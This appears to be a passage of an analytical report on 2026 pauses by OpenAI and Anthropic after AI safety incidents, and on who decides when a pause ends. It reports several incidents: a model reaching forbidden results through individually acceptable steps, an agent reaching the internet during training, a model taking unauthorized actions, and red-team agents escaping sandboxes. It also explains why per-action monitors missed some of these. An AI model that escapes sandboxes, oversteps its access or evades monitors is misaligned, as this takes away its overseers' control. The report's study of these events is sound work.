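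| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (September) | 11 days, until 1 October | Proof that the gap is closed, further attack tests | No figure; one model's training won't resume |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI suspended internal access because the model did unwanted things that earlier tests hadn't revealed. The existing checks judged one action at a time, so a persistent model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it.

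Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It gives no percentages, and the model may not have tried the same thing each time. OpenAI then restored access only for limited, monitored use. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

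The first version of the monitor was deliberately strict, and OpenAI has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Oesterle's smart home governor similarly becomes more lenient with experience.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at this level, even if the company never releases the model.

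On 18 August, OpenAI reported the two-week pause in training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million in computing costs, but this is for investigating the July incident. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore run only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that activity as before, which is equivalent to losing almost nine weeks a year. If computing power is what limits progress, permanent monitoring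 of this kind may slow the affected work more than a single two-week pause. This comparison is rough because the overhead varies a lot between types of work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own tests too. It had relied mostly on each test environment being configured correctly, and concluded that it needed several layers of protection. Testing resumed with a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must isolate their environments, check them before each evaluation and state exactly what the model may attack.

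Anthropic also paused trial-and-error training of its unreleased models in the riskier environments. It told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

An earlier freeze is better evidence of what such an interruption can achieve. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to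 their old work once they had met set conditions. Anthropic doesn't estimate what these measures cost, but they clearly delayed new features.

On 20 September, an agent gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company, quoted by NDTV Profit, said it would resume work only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

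OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which carries a report dated 24 October, says OpenAI puts the pause at 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, when only the affected run stopped, so the wider pause was probably somewhat shorter. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the model involved will not return to training. OpenAI gives no estimate of what it had spent on that model.

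OpenAI needed some agents to act, under close control, to find out when others could safely resume. A complete halt would have taught it little about its defences, so it used teams of agents to attack its research environments. They discovered previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

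OpenAI replaced its pause in training with a narrower restriction. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company now bars internet access when training its most advanced models. This removes a known danger and lets most of the work continue, although a model may learn less about using the live internet.

### Who decides when a pause ends

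The companies set nearly all of these conditions themselves and judged whether they had met them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, approves of the idea behind the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she says that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay. A condition is better than a date in principle, since two weeks may be too long for one repair and too short for another. But a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to decide early that it has met the condition, and Axios points out that the public has no assurance that companies will take enough time.

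OpenAI's experience shows how difficult the judgement is. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after strengthening its defences, and 23 days later an agent found another gap. This suggests that meeting the August conditions was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. It doesn't prove that the company restarted carelessly, because no test can find every weakness.

Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic plans to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of its incidents. METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Their findings can embarrass a company or help it repair its systems, but neither organisation can order it to stop.

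A company that pauses alone lets its competitors catch up. All the companies might prefer a slower pace, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between putting safety before speed within one company and coordinating the pace across the industry. It supports a lawful mechanism for coordination that outsiders could verify. Such a mechanism would need to define which work must stop, who may inspect the companies' computers, and what evidence is enough to start again.
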